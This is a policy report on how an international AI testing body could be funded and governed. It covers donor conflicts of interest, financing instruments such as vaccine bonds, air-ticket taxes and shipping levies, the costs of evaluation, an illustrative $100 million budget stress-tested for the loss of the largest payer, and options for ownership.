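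Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling donations to the UN AI Panel so that nobody can match a government's gift to a particular piece of work. Pooling works less well with only three or four donors, because the staff know whose withdrawal could close the laboratory. It also can't remove an interest that all the donors share. If every contributor to the AI Assessment Fund is a developer, pooling may stop testers from favouring one company but still leave them reluctant to upset the industry. Adding government money would help, as would having managers whom the contributors cannot appoint or dismiss.

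Recusal works when a conflict of interest is narrow. Four of the Panel's members have jobs at large technology companies. If one of them stepped aside from a passage about their employer, the 39 other members could still write it. The conflict was broader in a recent British case. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI, when Anthropic offered him a senior role. According to McDonald (2026), the science minister, officials learned of his plans on 31 July 2026 and agreed in August that he could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic.

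Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became known on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, the chair of a parliamentary committee, asked in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal. Clifford resigned on 6 September, with a handover until 6 November. In that period, officials barred new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and told Clifford to avoid any decision about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit the company. McDonald called these measures comprehensive but did not say when a conflict should be considered too serious for recusal. ARIA funds so much AI work that a chair recused from every discussion of AI could hardly lead the agency.

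Recusal also comes too late if the person stepping aside has already shaped the choices. Kahl gives the example of Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, who joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners and was funding 60 projects. One of them, which Bengio led at LawZero, the non-profit he founded, received a grant of up to £697,756.

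The government told the House of Lords that the advisory board had no role in choosing grants. That separation is important, but the board's members guide the programme's research focus, and the answer did not cover their declared interests or any recusals. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio. But an institution can keep an adviser out of the final decision without showing whether the adviser influenced the criteria.

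Publishing declarations of interests would let outsiders judge such cases. Practice varies widely, as Tucker and colleagues describe. The European Medicines Agency puts experts' declarations in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's approach, together with a standing committee and rules on recusal. Full publication may deter a few good candidates who value their privacy, but that seems acceptable for a panel that assesses some of the world's richest companies.

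The same openness should apply to contracts. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award £720,000, without competition, to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The money was to employ researchers and writers for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. The practical reason for choosing Mila was that the writers had to answer to the chair. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law required, but when a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that the assessment existed.

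A useful public record of a gift to a testing body would give the amount, its purpose and its end date, and whether it came as cash, computing credits or staff. It should also list the donor's investments in AI companies and any right the donor has to see or delay results before publication. Such a right matters more than the size of the gift. A testing body can replace a donor of $100,000 fairly easily, but even a small grant could defeat the purpose of a test if the agreement lets the donor hold back the report until the model is on sale.

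## Which financing instruments make payment more dependable?

Some financial instruments make it harder for a donor to stop paying. Long-term agreements that back bonds have the best record, because eleven governments have kept up their payments to a vaccine fund, some of them for almost twenty years. A tax reserved for a cause can still be redirected, as France showed in 2025 when it took the best-known one away from global health. The three versions proposed for AI are weaker. One is a donation that companies could refuse, another relies on long-term promises that no government has made, and the last would raise about a third of the cost of a minimal national testing centre.

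### Signed agreements and promissory notes

A multi-year agreement protects a fund from yearly budget votes only if the legislature approves all the money at once. If a parliament is 90% likely to approve each of four yearly instalments, and the votes are independent, the chance that it approves all four is 66%, compared with 90% for a single vote on the whole sum. The benefit of a single vote would be smaller in practice, because the same politicians often vote each year and so the votes are not independent.

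Donors seem more likely to pay once they have signed an agreement. In the Global Fund's 2022 round, they paid 97% of the money they had signed for but only 75% of what they had pledged, according to the fund's accounts. Some of that difference must arise because governments that expect to pay are more willing to sign. And Britain halved its contribution to the Green Climate Fund even after signing an agreement.

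Donors can also give promissory notes instead of cash. The Green Climate Fund can approve projects against these notes, so approvals need not wait for a slow treasury to send the cash. But the notes earn no interest. The fund held $4.7 billion in notes in September 2025, which as cash would have earned $188 million a year at 4% interest. A government that no longer wanted to pay could also refuse to honour its note after the fund had counted the money as paid.

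### Vaccine bonds

Governments sign binding pledges to pay the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) fixed instalments over up to 20 years. IFFIm borrows against these pledges by selling bonds to investors. It gives the proceeds to the vaccine alliance Gavi and repays the investors as the instalments arrive.

An institution that borrows to spend pledged money early must pay interest. Suppose a donor binds itself to pay a testing laboratory $20 million a year for ten years. The laboratory wants to spend $40 million a year for the first three years, so it borrows the extra $20 million a year at 4% and repays it over the remaining seven.

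| | Years 1–3, each year | Years 4–10, each year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money as it arrives | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Borrow to spend early | 40 | 9.6 | 187.2 |

*Invented example, $ million.*

Interest costs $12.8 million, or about 6% of the donor's money, which could be worth paying if early tests prevent an accident. The bigger problem is that the laboratory's budget falls by three quarters in year 4, so it has to dismiss most of its staff. Early spending suits vaccines better, because a child vaccinated this year usually doesn't need the same vaccine again in year 4, whereas a laboratory has to test each new model.

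IFFIm borrows cheaply. In April 2026 it sold $1 billion of five-year bonds paying 4%, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*. On average, its bonds have cost a tenth of a percentage point more than its donors' own borrowing, or $1 million a year for every billion borrowed. A government could therefore save a little by borrowing the money itself and paying Gavi at once, but IFFIm lets it spread its payments over many years while the vaccines arrive now. By mid-2025, 142 million children had been immunised before the donors' money came in, according to Gavi's *IFFIm Chair Report* (2025).

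By the end of 2025, donors had paid IFFIm $6 billion, and it had passed on $6.6 billion. IFFIm reports only occasional delays in donors' payments, which it describes as administrative and too small to affect its finances. Britain's first agreement, for £1.38 billion over 20 years, dates from 2006 and had outlasted seven prime ministers by the end of 2025. France still had instalments to pay under agreements from 2007 and 2017. France's record is stronger evidence of dependable payment because the country has been cutting other health aid. ONE (2026), a campaign group, puts France's contribution to the Global Fund for 2026 to 2028 at €660 million, down from €1,596 million in the previous three years.

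Investors probably make donors more likely to pay. A government that defaulted on its IFFIm commitment would alarm the investors who buy its own debt, and rating agencies pay attention to the agreements. Fitch's *International Finance Facility for Immunisation* (2026) cites the binding nature of donors' commitments in support of its assessment.

But this record covers only governments that were willing to bind themselves. The United States, which accounts for most of the money missing from the health and climate funds, is not among IFFIm's eleven donors. Donors are also slow to sign. They promised IFFIm $767 million at Gavi's pledging summit in June 2025, less than a tenth of that round, and IFFIm had recorded none of it as a binding pledge by the end of the year. Britain's first payment under a £461 million agreement it signed in 2022 fell due in October 2026, beginning a harder test of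 its reliability. IFFIm's next accounts should show whether the money arrived.

If a donor stops paying, the bonds make matters worse. In the example above, a laboratory whose donor quit after year 5 would have no income and still owe investors $46 million. IFFIm guards against this by limiting its net borrowing to about 76% of the present value of its pledges and holding enough cash to cover a year of debt payments. At the end of 2025 it had borrowed about 60%. Its donors can also legally pay less if countries eligible for its vaccine money fall into long arrears with the International Monetary Fund. None was in such arrears in March 2026.

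IFFIm also guards against exchange-rate movements, which cost the Green Climate Fund $1.4 billion. It uses swaps, which are contracts to exchange future payments in euros or pounds for dollars. In 2025 currency movements raised the value of its pledges by $256 million, but it lost $214 million on the swaps. If the dollar had risen instead, gains on the swaps would have offset most of the fall in the pledges' value.

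These arrangements are expensive for a small body. IFFIm has no employees, but it spent $5.6 million in 2025 on treasury management and governance. That is just over 1% of the $440 million it gave Gavi that year, but it would be more than a quarter of the laboratory's $20 million. A simple bank loan would cost less to administer, though the lender would still want donors it could trust to keep their promises.

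### The tax on air tickets

In July 2006 France began adding a small charge to air tickets, largely to fund Unitaid, an agency that pays for treatments and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The charge was a domestic tax that several countries agreed to coordinate, and no global authority could collect it, according to Brookings (2016). Cameroon, Chile, South Korea and others adopted versions, while Norway gave Unitaid part of a carbon tax, according to the Leading Group's *Airline ticket levy information sheet* (2023).

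The charge can raise a lot of money while taking little from each passenger. At current French rates, a flight from Paris to Tokyo would raise €15,200 if it carried 260 economy passengers paying €40 each and 40 business passengers paying €120 each, with nobody connecting from another flight. The United Nations says the ticket charge has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006.

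Supporters thought such a tax would be safe from budget disputes. Unitaid (2024) reported that President Emmanuel Macron reconfirmed France's commitment to the model in June 2024. But since 1 March 2025, the first €270 million a year has gone instead to a French transport infrastructure agency and the rest to the general budget, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *Instructions for drawing up the "solidarity rate" declaration* (2026). France kept the tax and more than doubled its rates in the same year's budget, as Proto Thema's *France flight costs rise from March after government more than doubles tax* (2025) reported.

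Even after the change, Friends of the Global Fund Europe (2025), an advocacy group, described France's solidarity taxes as a source of stable money "free from short-term budgetary pressures". That had been roughly true for almost two decades. But a later finance law can redirect a tax that an earlier one reserved, and a government with a deficit is particularly tempted to do this when the tax is successful.

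France has since joined eight other countries in a coalition for new levies on premium flights. Airlines and their suppliers oppose the levies, and ATAG (2025), an industry group, describes its efforts to warn governments of the drawbacks. An AI tax would probably meet similar lobbying before it raised any money.

### Charges that follow the trade

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets safety rules for ships. Its *Resolution A.726(17)* (1991) bases about 85% of members' dues on the tonnage of their merchant fleets and roughly a tenth on the UN's scale of assessments. Members share about 3% equally.

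Members owe £38.1 million for 2026. If the 1991 proportions still hold, about £32 million of that is based on tonnage. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the ten largest registries, including Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and China, have about 70% of the world's commercial fleet, so they would owe about £23 million of the tonnage charge.

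The IMO collects its dues much more reliably than the UN does. By 31 October 2025 it had received 97% of the year's dues, although 17 members had paid nothing, according to IMO's *Council, 135th session (C 135), 19 to 21 November, 2025* (2025). A month later, the UN had collected about 76% of its regular budget. IMO members that fall behind can lose their votes, and a state that wants a seat on the Council must have paid its dues or agreed a payment schedule. The UN also takes away votes, so the IMO's formula for dues, which depends on the size of each member's ship registry, probably matters more. The United States does not have one of the ten largest registries, so its refusal to pay would do far less damage at the IMO than at the UN. The IMO is still exposed to its own large payers, and at the same point in 2023 it had received only 83% of its dues.

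Dues based on computing power or developers' revenue would make an AI safety institution depend on the United States even more than the UN does, because the US share would exceed the 22% it already resists paying there. The formula would still be fair in the sense that the countries with the most AI to test would pay the most.

A second shipping arrangement avoids government budgets. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay victims of tanker spills with money from companies that receive oil by sea. Under a treaty, governments report which companies received more than 150,000 tonnes in a year. The main fund bills those companies directly, and a government owes the money only if it has volunteered to pay.

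To cover its general costs, the fund charged just over half a penny per tonne of oil received in 2024, according to IOPC Funds (2025). A company that received 10 million tonnes owed £55,355. The fund charges separately for large spills, so the same company would owe another £104,126 for one 2024 accident if it had also received 10 million tonnes in 2023.

The arrangement fails when governments do not report. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had missing reports, and the Dominican Republic's missing reports went back to 1999, according to IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). But these gaps seem to have little effect on income. In September 2023, when 38 states had failed to report, the reports received still covered 95% of the expected oil, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023).

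If a state's reports or its companies' payments are at least two years overdue, the fund delays any compensation it owes that state's authorities, which is a sensible penalty. In February 2026 this applied to 15 states, including Russia and Venezuela, according to IOPC Funds' *Report on the applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026). The delay does not apply to victims other than public authorities. But even a willing company may be unable to pay. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* describes Iran's request for leniency towards countries whose payments have been blocked by sanctions.

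### Fees, endowments and reserves

Some institutions sell services. The International Organization for Standardization earned nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of its standards, and the UN's telecommunications agency got 20.9% of its 2024 budget from publications, filing fees and similar charges, according to Curl. If that fee income fell by a third, the agency would lose about 7% of its budget. Fees work well when a customer needs the service. They are a poor way to fund a public warning about a dangerous model, because the warning helps everyone and the developer would prefer not to pay for it.

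An endowment removes the need for yearly donor payments by investing a large gift and spending the returns. If the investments earned 4.7% a year, as IFFIm's did in 2025, and prices rose by 2% a year, the fund could spend about 2.7% a year without shrinking in real terms. A laboratory with a $20 million annual budget would therefore need roughly $740 million, or 37 times its budget, before it opened. A temporary endowment, which also spends the original gift, is more realistic. At 4% interest, $162 million would pay out $20 million a year for ten years, though inflation would reduce what the later payments could buy.

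Donors cannot cancel a payment they have already made, so an endowment is the strongest protection against a change of government. None of the health and climate funds described earlier relies on one, and few donors would give an untested laboratory ten years of funding up front. Poor investment returns can also shrink an endowment. And because an endowed laboratory does not need its funding renewed, donors lose a way to correct it if it does bad work.

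Cash reserves are cheaper. A laboratory that spends $20 million a year would need $10 million to cover six months if every donor stopped paying. If only a donor providing 22% of the budget stopped, the same reserve would fill the gap for about 27 months. That is long enough to find another donor or reduce staff gradually, but the laboratory would then have to refill the reserve.

The oil fund's rules provide for a reserve. According to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025), its members set its working capital at £19 million for 2026. That is about three times its administrative budget, but the reserve must also cover compensation. The UN had reserves too, but it emptied several accounts in 2025 because its largest payer's debt outlasted the money.

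### Which remedy for which cause?

| Cause of shortfall | Most useful remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget votes | One vote on a binding agreement | A later parliament may still refuse |
| Change of government | Bond-backed agreement or endowment | Reluctant donors will not sign or pay up front |
| Late payment | Cash reserve | Somebody has to refill it |
| Falling currency | Currency swaps | Fees and possible demands for collateral |
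| Refusal by one large payer | Charges spread over many payers | In AI, the activity is concentrated too |
| Old money presented as new | A new tax, in part | The government can cut other aid |

Bonds do not make a donor more willing to pay, and if the donor defaults, the loss falls on investors or on the institution's later work. A donor that keeps paying may still shift the risk to other programmes. When France's aid budget shrinks, the Global Fund takes more of the cut because France's instalments to IFFIm are binding. Making payments to every health programme binding would protect the programmes from one another, but it would leave a government almost no room in its budget to respond to a new disease.

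### A donation on technology transactions

In July 2025 the Secretary-General suggested that a group of large technology platforms could give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions" to the proposed Global Fund for AI. The United Nations did not define those transactions or estimate their total value. The table shows how large that value would have to be.

| Money to raise | Transactions needed at 0.01% | Transactions needed at 0.05% |
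|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
| $3 billion | $30 trillion | $6 trillion |

The amount in the first row would fund a medium-sized testing body, and a few large companies might be able to raise it. The other rows show the start-up range for the Global Fund for AI. Raising $3 billion over four years, even at the higher rate, would require $1.5 trillion of transactions a year, so the companies would have to count much more than AI sales.

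The proposal needs no treaty or tax law, because the payments would be donations. But any company could refuse to join, leave after a bad year or choose a narrow definition of "relevant". The Secretary-General's report cites the air ticket charge as an inspiration, but airlines had to pay that charge. A compulsory version would need a law in each participating country, and a government could then easily keep the revenue, as France has done.

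The fund would spend the money on building basic AI capacity in poorer countries. Depending on technology companies is less of a problem for that work than it would be for testing. A testing body funded by the same donations would depend on the companies whose models it examined. Because those companies could stop paying, they would have more influence over it than they would under a compulsory tax.

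### AI development bonds

The same UN report suggests AI development bonds modelled on IFFIm. It says that borrowing nearly doubled Gavi's funding in IFFIm's first five years, and that the model would suit data centres, which need a lot of money before they are useful. The model might suit a secure testing facility for the same reason, but it would not suit researchers' salaries, which continue after the borrowed money is spent.

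These bonds would not require a new treaty, but each donor would need legal authority to bind itself for ten or twenty years. Governments could refuse by not signing, and none has yet made a pledge that the Global Fund for AI could borrow against. If the bonds were sold before such pledges were made, investors would have only governments' stated intentions to rely on.

A clear advantage of funding testing with government-backed bonds is that AI companies would have no say over the budget. Investors would want their money back whatever the tests found. That independence would disappear if developers made some of the pledges, because a company angry about a report could threaten both the repayments and the laboratory.

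### Compulsory audit fees

Curl proposes that governments require leading AI companies to pay an international body to audit them. Curl estimates that about 45 companies paying around $200,000 each would raise $10 million a year. Those figures multiply to $9 million and, more importantly, the estimate leaves out the cost of doing the audits.

The think tank IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, one fee would pay for one tester for about seven months, and all 45 fees would support about 26 testers. That might be enough for fairly routine checks, but not for a detailed search for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models. The next table shows the fees needed to cover IFP's two budgets for the American testing centre.

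| Yearly cost | Fee for each of 45 companies | Fee for each of 5 companies |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| $26 million, minimal centre | $0.58 million | $5.2 million |
| $84 million, full centre | $1.87 million | $16.8 million |

Much higher fees would still be affordable. Curl notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial reporting law. That is more than each of 45 AI companies would pay for the full centre. But these companies differ greatly in size, so a flat fee that is trivial for Google might strain a start-up. Charging only the five largest developers would avoid this problem, but each would then supply 20% of the income.

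Each member state would have to pass a law requiring companies to accept the audits and pay for them, and a treaty could set common rules. But the United States, whose participation matters most, could refuse, and its developers would then have no duty under US law to pay or to open their models to the auditors.

The oil fund offers a partial solution to this problem. It charges for oil where a company receives it, regardless of where the oil was loaded. A group of countries could similarly charge AI companies on sales within their markets, wherever the companies had trained their models. If those sales came to $100 billion a year, a charge of 0.05% would raise $50 million. An American company could avoid the charge only by giving up those customers, though the US government might retaliate with tariffs. The charge would not give testers access to a model, so the participating countries would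 have to demand that separately as a condition of sale.

Compulsory fees would make the body depend on the industry's size, but less on any company's goodwill. No company could choose a gentler auditor or withdraw its fee after a bad result, which would remove the arrangement that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. The body would still face some pressure to be lenient, because with flat fees it would lose 22% of its income if audit findings drove ten of the 45 companies out of the market. A charge on total sales would reduce that loss, because customers would probably move to the remaining companies, which would still pay the charge.

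## How could an international AI evaluation body be financed?

An international body could test the most advanced AI models for about $100 million a year, roughly what Britain, the United States and Canada together spend on their national institutes. If most of that came from dues and the body had a reserve, it could keep testing for two years without its largest contributor. But the money would not give it access to unreleased models, and the United States already opposes a UN panel that only writes reports.

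### What different functions cost

In 2024 Curl estimated what an international AI organisation would cost for each of six functions. The estimates draw on the budgets of 20 existing organisations and projects, from the UN's climate panel at $10 million a year to the International Space Station at $3 billion.

| Function | Cost a year | Main difficulty besides the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | Nobody can predict AI's abilities well |
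| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million | Governments resist giving up decisions |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | Leading states have little reason to defer |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion | Each sector needs its own expertise |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | Companies can outbid governments for computing and talent |
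| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion | Companies guard their models, and some regions lack internet access |

These ranges show what governments already pay for similar work, so they are of little use for estimating what an AI test would cost. Evaluation is not one of the six functions, but it is closest to enforcing standards and managing risks, and $100 million is towards the bottom of both ranges. Curl also expected an AI panel to need more money than the climate panel, because it would have to report more often than volunteers could manage. The UN AI Panel has nevertheless relied on unpaid members.

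### Testing the best models costs more than it did

Many tests now measure agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. Older tests mostly consisted of questions, and evaluators could often cut the number of questions by a factor of 100 or more without changing how models ranked. For agents, the best general method reduces testing by a factor of 2 to 3.5, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One project it describes spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine sets of agent tests, once each. Repeating every test eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000.

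By October 2026, running one set of tests once could cost nearly as much as that whole project. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 77 long computer tasks, with up to three hours for each. The estimated cost was $285 for the cheapest model and $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest. Actual costs could be lower, because these estimates use list prices and ignore discounts for text that a model reads repeatedly. For every model, at least 83% of the spending went on tasks it never solved. Testers cannot avoid this expense, because they don't know in advance which tasks a new model will fail.

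Stopping tests early saves money but can make a model look weaker than it is. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that with 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task, the best current models could reliably complete cyberattack exercises that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could complete exercises that take about 14 hours. At a constant price per token, the larger allowance could cost up to 20 times as much.

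In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. An evaluation body's costs would therefore rise if it tested each new leading model, which is the job governments mainly want done, and fall if it instead checked whether cheap models had caught up with last year's best.

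### A budget of $100 million

| Item | $ million a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 49 | 140 people at $350,000 each |
| General overheads | 5 | 10% of staff costs |
| Outside specialists | 5 | 10% of staff costs and overheads |
| Computing | 20 | 8 models, 10 sets of tests, 8 repeats, $30,581 a pass |
| Secure facilities | 8 | Two sites at $4 million each |
| Travel | 3 | 600 trips at $5,000 each |
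| Reserve | 10 | 10% of income |
| Total | 100 | |

*Illustrative budget, with rounded figures.*

The first three lines follow IFP's method for costing the American testing centre. Its flat rate of $350,000 is too high for support staff and too low for senior researchers. IFP doesn't cost secure sites, travel or a reserve separately, so those figures are guesses.

Computing is the least certain cost in this budget. IFP's rule of 8% of staff costs and overheads would give about $4 million, less than a quarter of the amount budgeted here. The 640 passes would cost only $182,000 if every model were as cheap to run as the cheapest one Li and colleagues tested, but $60 million if prices for the top models tripled within a year, the slowest rise in Gundlach and colleagues' range. At the higher figure, the body would have to test fewer models or repeat the tests less often. Dropping the hardest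 tasks would also save money, but those are the most likely to reveal a dangerous new ability.

The $90 million left after the yearly payment into the reserve would support four functions.

| Function | Staff | Other costs included | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | 60 | Computing, secure facilities | 49 |
| Management and publication | 20 | General overheads | 12 |
| Developing new tests | 40 | Outside specialists | 19 |
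| Training members' own testers | 20 | Travel | 10 |

Testing and publishing the results are the core of the work, and cost $61 million together.

### Losing the largest payer for two years

Suppose the body could raise its $100 million in one of three ways:

- **Mostly dues:** $80 million in dues and $20 million in gifts.
- **Mostly gifts:** $20 million in dues and $80 million in gifts.
- **Dues plus fees:** $60 million in dues and $40 million in compulsory audit fees from developers.

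The largest payer is a state that owes 22% of the dues, the maximum share for a UN member. It also gives 38% of any gifts, which was the American share of pledges in the Global Fund's 2022 round. The state stops paying after three years, when the body has a reserve of $30 million. The body stops saving and spends up to half of the reserve in each of the next two years. It cuts training first, then new tests, and core work last.

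In the last row of the next table, five developers pay equal fees, and the four based in the state that leaves stop paying too.

| Funding | Income lost | Income left | Cuts with the reserve | Cuts without a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dues | 25.2 | 74.8 | 0.2 from training | All training, 5.2 from new tests |
| Mostly gifts | 34.8 | 65.2 | 9.8 from training | All training, 14.8 from new tests |
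| Dues plus fees | 13.2 | 86.8 | None | 3.2 from training |
| Dues plus fees, and four companies leave | 45.2 | 54.8 | All training, 10.2 from new tests | All training, all new tests, 6.2 from core work |

*$ million a year.*

With a reserve, the body can continue its core work in every case. For the first two years, having a reserve matters more than where the money comes from, because a body funded mostly by gifts with a reserve makes smaller cuts than one funded mostly by dues without a reserve. But the reserve would be empty by the third year in every case except the third row, where the body would have spent only $6.4 million of it. In the other cases, the body would then have to make the cuts in the last column.

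The table understates the risk of relying on gifts, because it assumes that every other donor keeps giving as before. In 2025 most large donors to the Global Fund cut their pledges in the same round. If the remaining donors in the table gave 20% less, the body funded mostly by gifts would lose another $10 million a year and would have to stop all training and half of its work on new tests, even with the reserve.

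Fees give the best result if companies pay on their sales in member countries, because this protects the body. They give the worst result if the duty to pay depends on a developer's home state, because one government can then take away nearly half of the body's income.

A two-year pause in developing new tests would also do more harm than the table suggests. IFP expects a good test to last many years before it needs a major update, which seems optimistic. Li and colleagues published their original 46 tasks in 2026, then repaired them and added 31 more later that year.

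### Curl's five principles

The most demanding of Curl's principles for funding an AI organisation is that it should be able to do its core work even if it lost every voluntary contribution. The version funded mostly by dues passes, because its $80 million in dues covers the $61 million cost of core work. Dues would still exceed that cost by $1.4 million if the largest payer withheld its share. The version funded mostly by gifts fails, because its $20 million in dues would cover only about a third of the core cost. The version funded by dues and fees receives no gifts, so this loss would not affect it.

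Curl defends this principle on the grounds that an AI organisation will have to make decisions that anger large members, since almost any finding could seem to favour the United States or China. The article cites observers who thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing Chinese contributions. That is a suspicion about motives, but a testing body whose donors could close it would face the same suspicion whenever it delayed a report.

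Another principle is that dues should rise with what a member gains from the organisation, as they do at the World Trade Organization, which charges by share of trade. For an AI body, this conflicts with the need to survive a member's withdrawal. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If dues followed computing capacity, it would owe $60 million of the $80 million in dues. If the United States then withdrew and stopped its gifts too, the body would have $32 million left, about half of what the core work costs. Curl also wants a cap on dues, which matters more here than the formula for setting them.

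Curl wants the organisation to be flexible with members that cannot pay but able to punish those that refuse to. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece could not easily pay both its own research institutes and CERN, the European physics laboratory, so CERN temporarily suspended Greece's fees. An AI body could afford to do the same for a small member, since suspending the fees of one that owes 0.5% of the dues would cost only $400,000 a year. Punishing a large member is harder. Curl suggests withholding benefits such as model evaluations, but a warning about a dangerous model is most useful to the government of the country where its developer is based. Withholding evaluations from that government would make them less useful to everybody.

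The principle on earmarked gifts calls for formal rules, including a list of restrictions the organisation will accept. In Curl's example, a donor may restrict its money to vaccines, but not to vaccines made in its own country. A testing body could accept money restricted to tests of cyberattack skills and refuse money restricted to tests of one rival's models. Such rules matter most when money is short. If $10 million of the remaining gifts in the second row of the table could pay only for training, managers could not cut training and would have to cut the $9.8 million from new tests.

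Curl's last principle is that the organisation should earn some of its own income. Audits would bring in $10 million a year by the article's estimate, enough to cover half of the computing budget. Covering the $40 million in the example from audits would take four times that income, or $8 million from each of five developers, and a law requiring them to pay.

### Who should own it?

The strongest argument for a treaty body is that one agreement could secure both its funding and its access to AI developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks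 were unacceptable. The same treaty could set dues to pay for the audits, as dues do for most nuclear inspections.

The idea has some high-level political support. One candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general wants AI regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). But negotiating a treaty with dues would probably take years, and Guterres wants countries to have safeguards within one year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Scholefield and colleagues also accept that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. Governments would therefore be giving a new body the power to stop a valuable industry based on immature science, and a state that disputed a decision and lost might well stop paying.

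A small coalition could start sooner and might be safer financially. If ten states each paid $10 million a year, losing one would cost the body the same amount it puts into its reserve annually, so it could pause those contributions instead of cutting its work. None of the three mixes in the stress test does as well without drawing on savings. A coalition might also build its own models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce models close to the best. That plan is for development rather than testing, but members could examine the models they built without a company's permission.

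Starting small leaves most countries without a say. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence without most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and that this could deepen existing inequalities. Those countries now have an alternative in China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). A coalition of rich states could offer outsiders free training and board seats, but it would have to budget for them from the start, and in the example training is the first item cut.

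Governments can avoid transferring money by leaving the work to their national institutes. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop whose participants saw the institutes as evaluators, developers of standards and coordinators of outside testers, with a network linking their work. If one government closes its institute, the others lose a partner but keep their income. Each government also keeps its secrets to itself.

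This arrangement can waste money, however. If ten institutes each ran the $20 million computing programme, they would spend $200 million, much of it on the same tests of the same models. Some repetition is useful as a check, but Hugging Face points out that evaluators often publish a single score without the detailed records that would let others build on their work. Sharing those records would save a good deal of money without a treaty or a common budget. Even then, Curl points out, the arrangement would work best among governments that already cooperate.

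Philanthropy's advantage is speed. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, propose that one or more donors pay for 50 to 60 experts to work together for three years, after which the UN could take over the institution. They put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars. That is plausible, since salaries and associated costs at IFP's rate would be $53 million to $63 million, excluding computing. The experts would mainly help governments write compatible rules and standards, so a testing body would cost more.

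Harris and Deb cite as a precedent the $1 billion gift to UN causes that Ted Turner, the American media owner, announced in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. The UN Foundation, which Turner created to handle the gift, has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors. Harris and Deb want checks on the funders' power, which would be essential. Deb was a managing director at the Omidyar Network, which later gave money to the UN AI Panel, and Ahmed's reporting shows how quickly such ties can lead to a dispute about a body's independence.

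The handover is the plan's weak point because the UN would need to find about $21 million a year if it took on 60 experts, and its members have been cutting its budget. Donors could reduce the risk of a shortfall by giving only if governments agree, before the first expert is hired, to start paying dues in year 3.

### American opposition

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus. Less than six months later, in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members and voted against them. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member.

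The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian work rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

The Panel only reviews existing research. If Washington considers that an overreach, it is very unlikely to accept a UN body that inspects American companies' unreleased models and bills the US government. Founders should therefore plan from the start to operate without the largest payer, at least under the present administration, rather than treat its absence as a two-year emergency.

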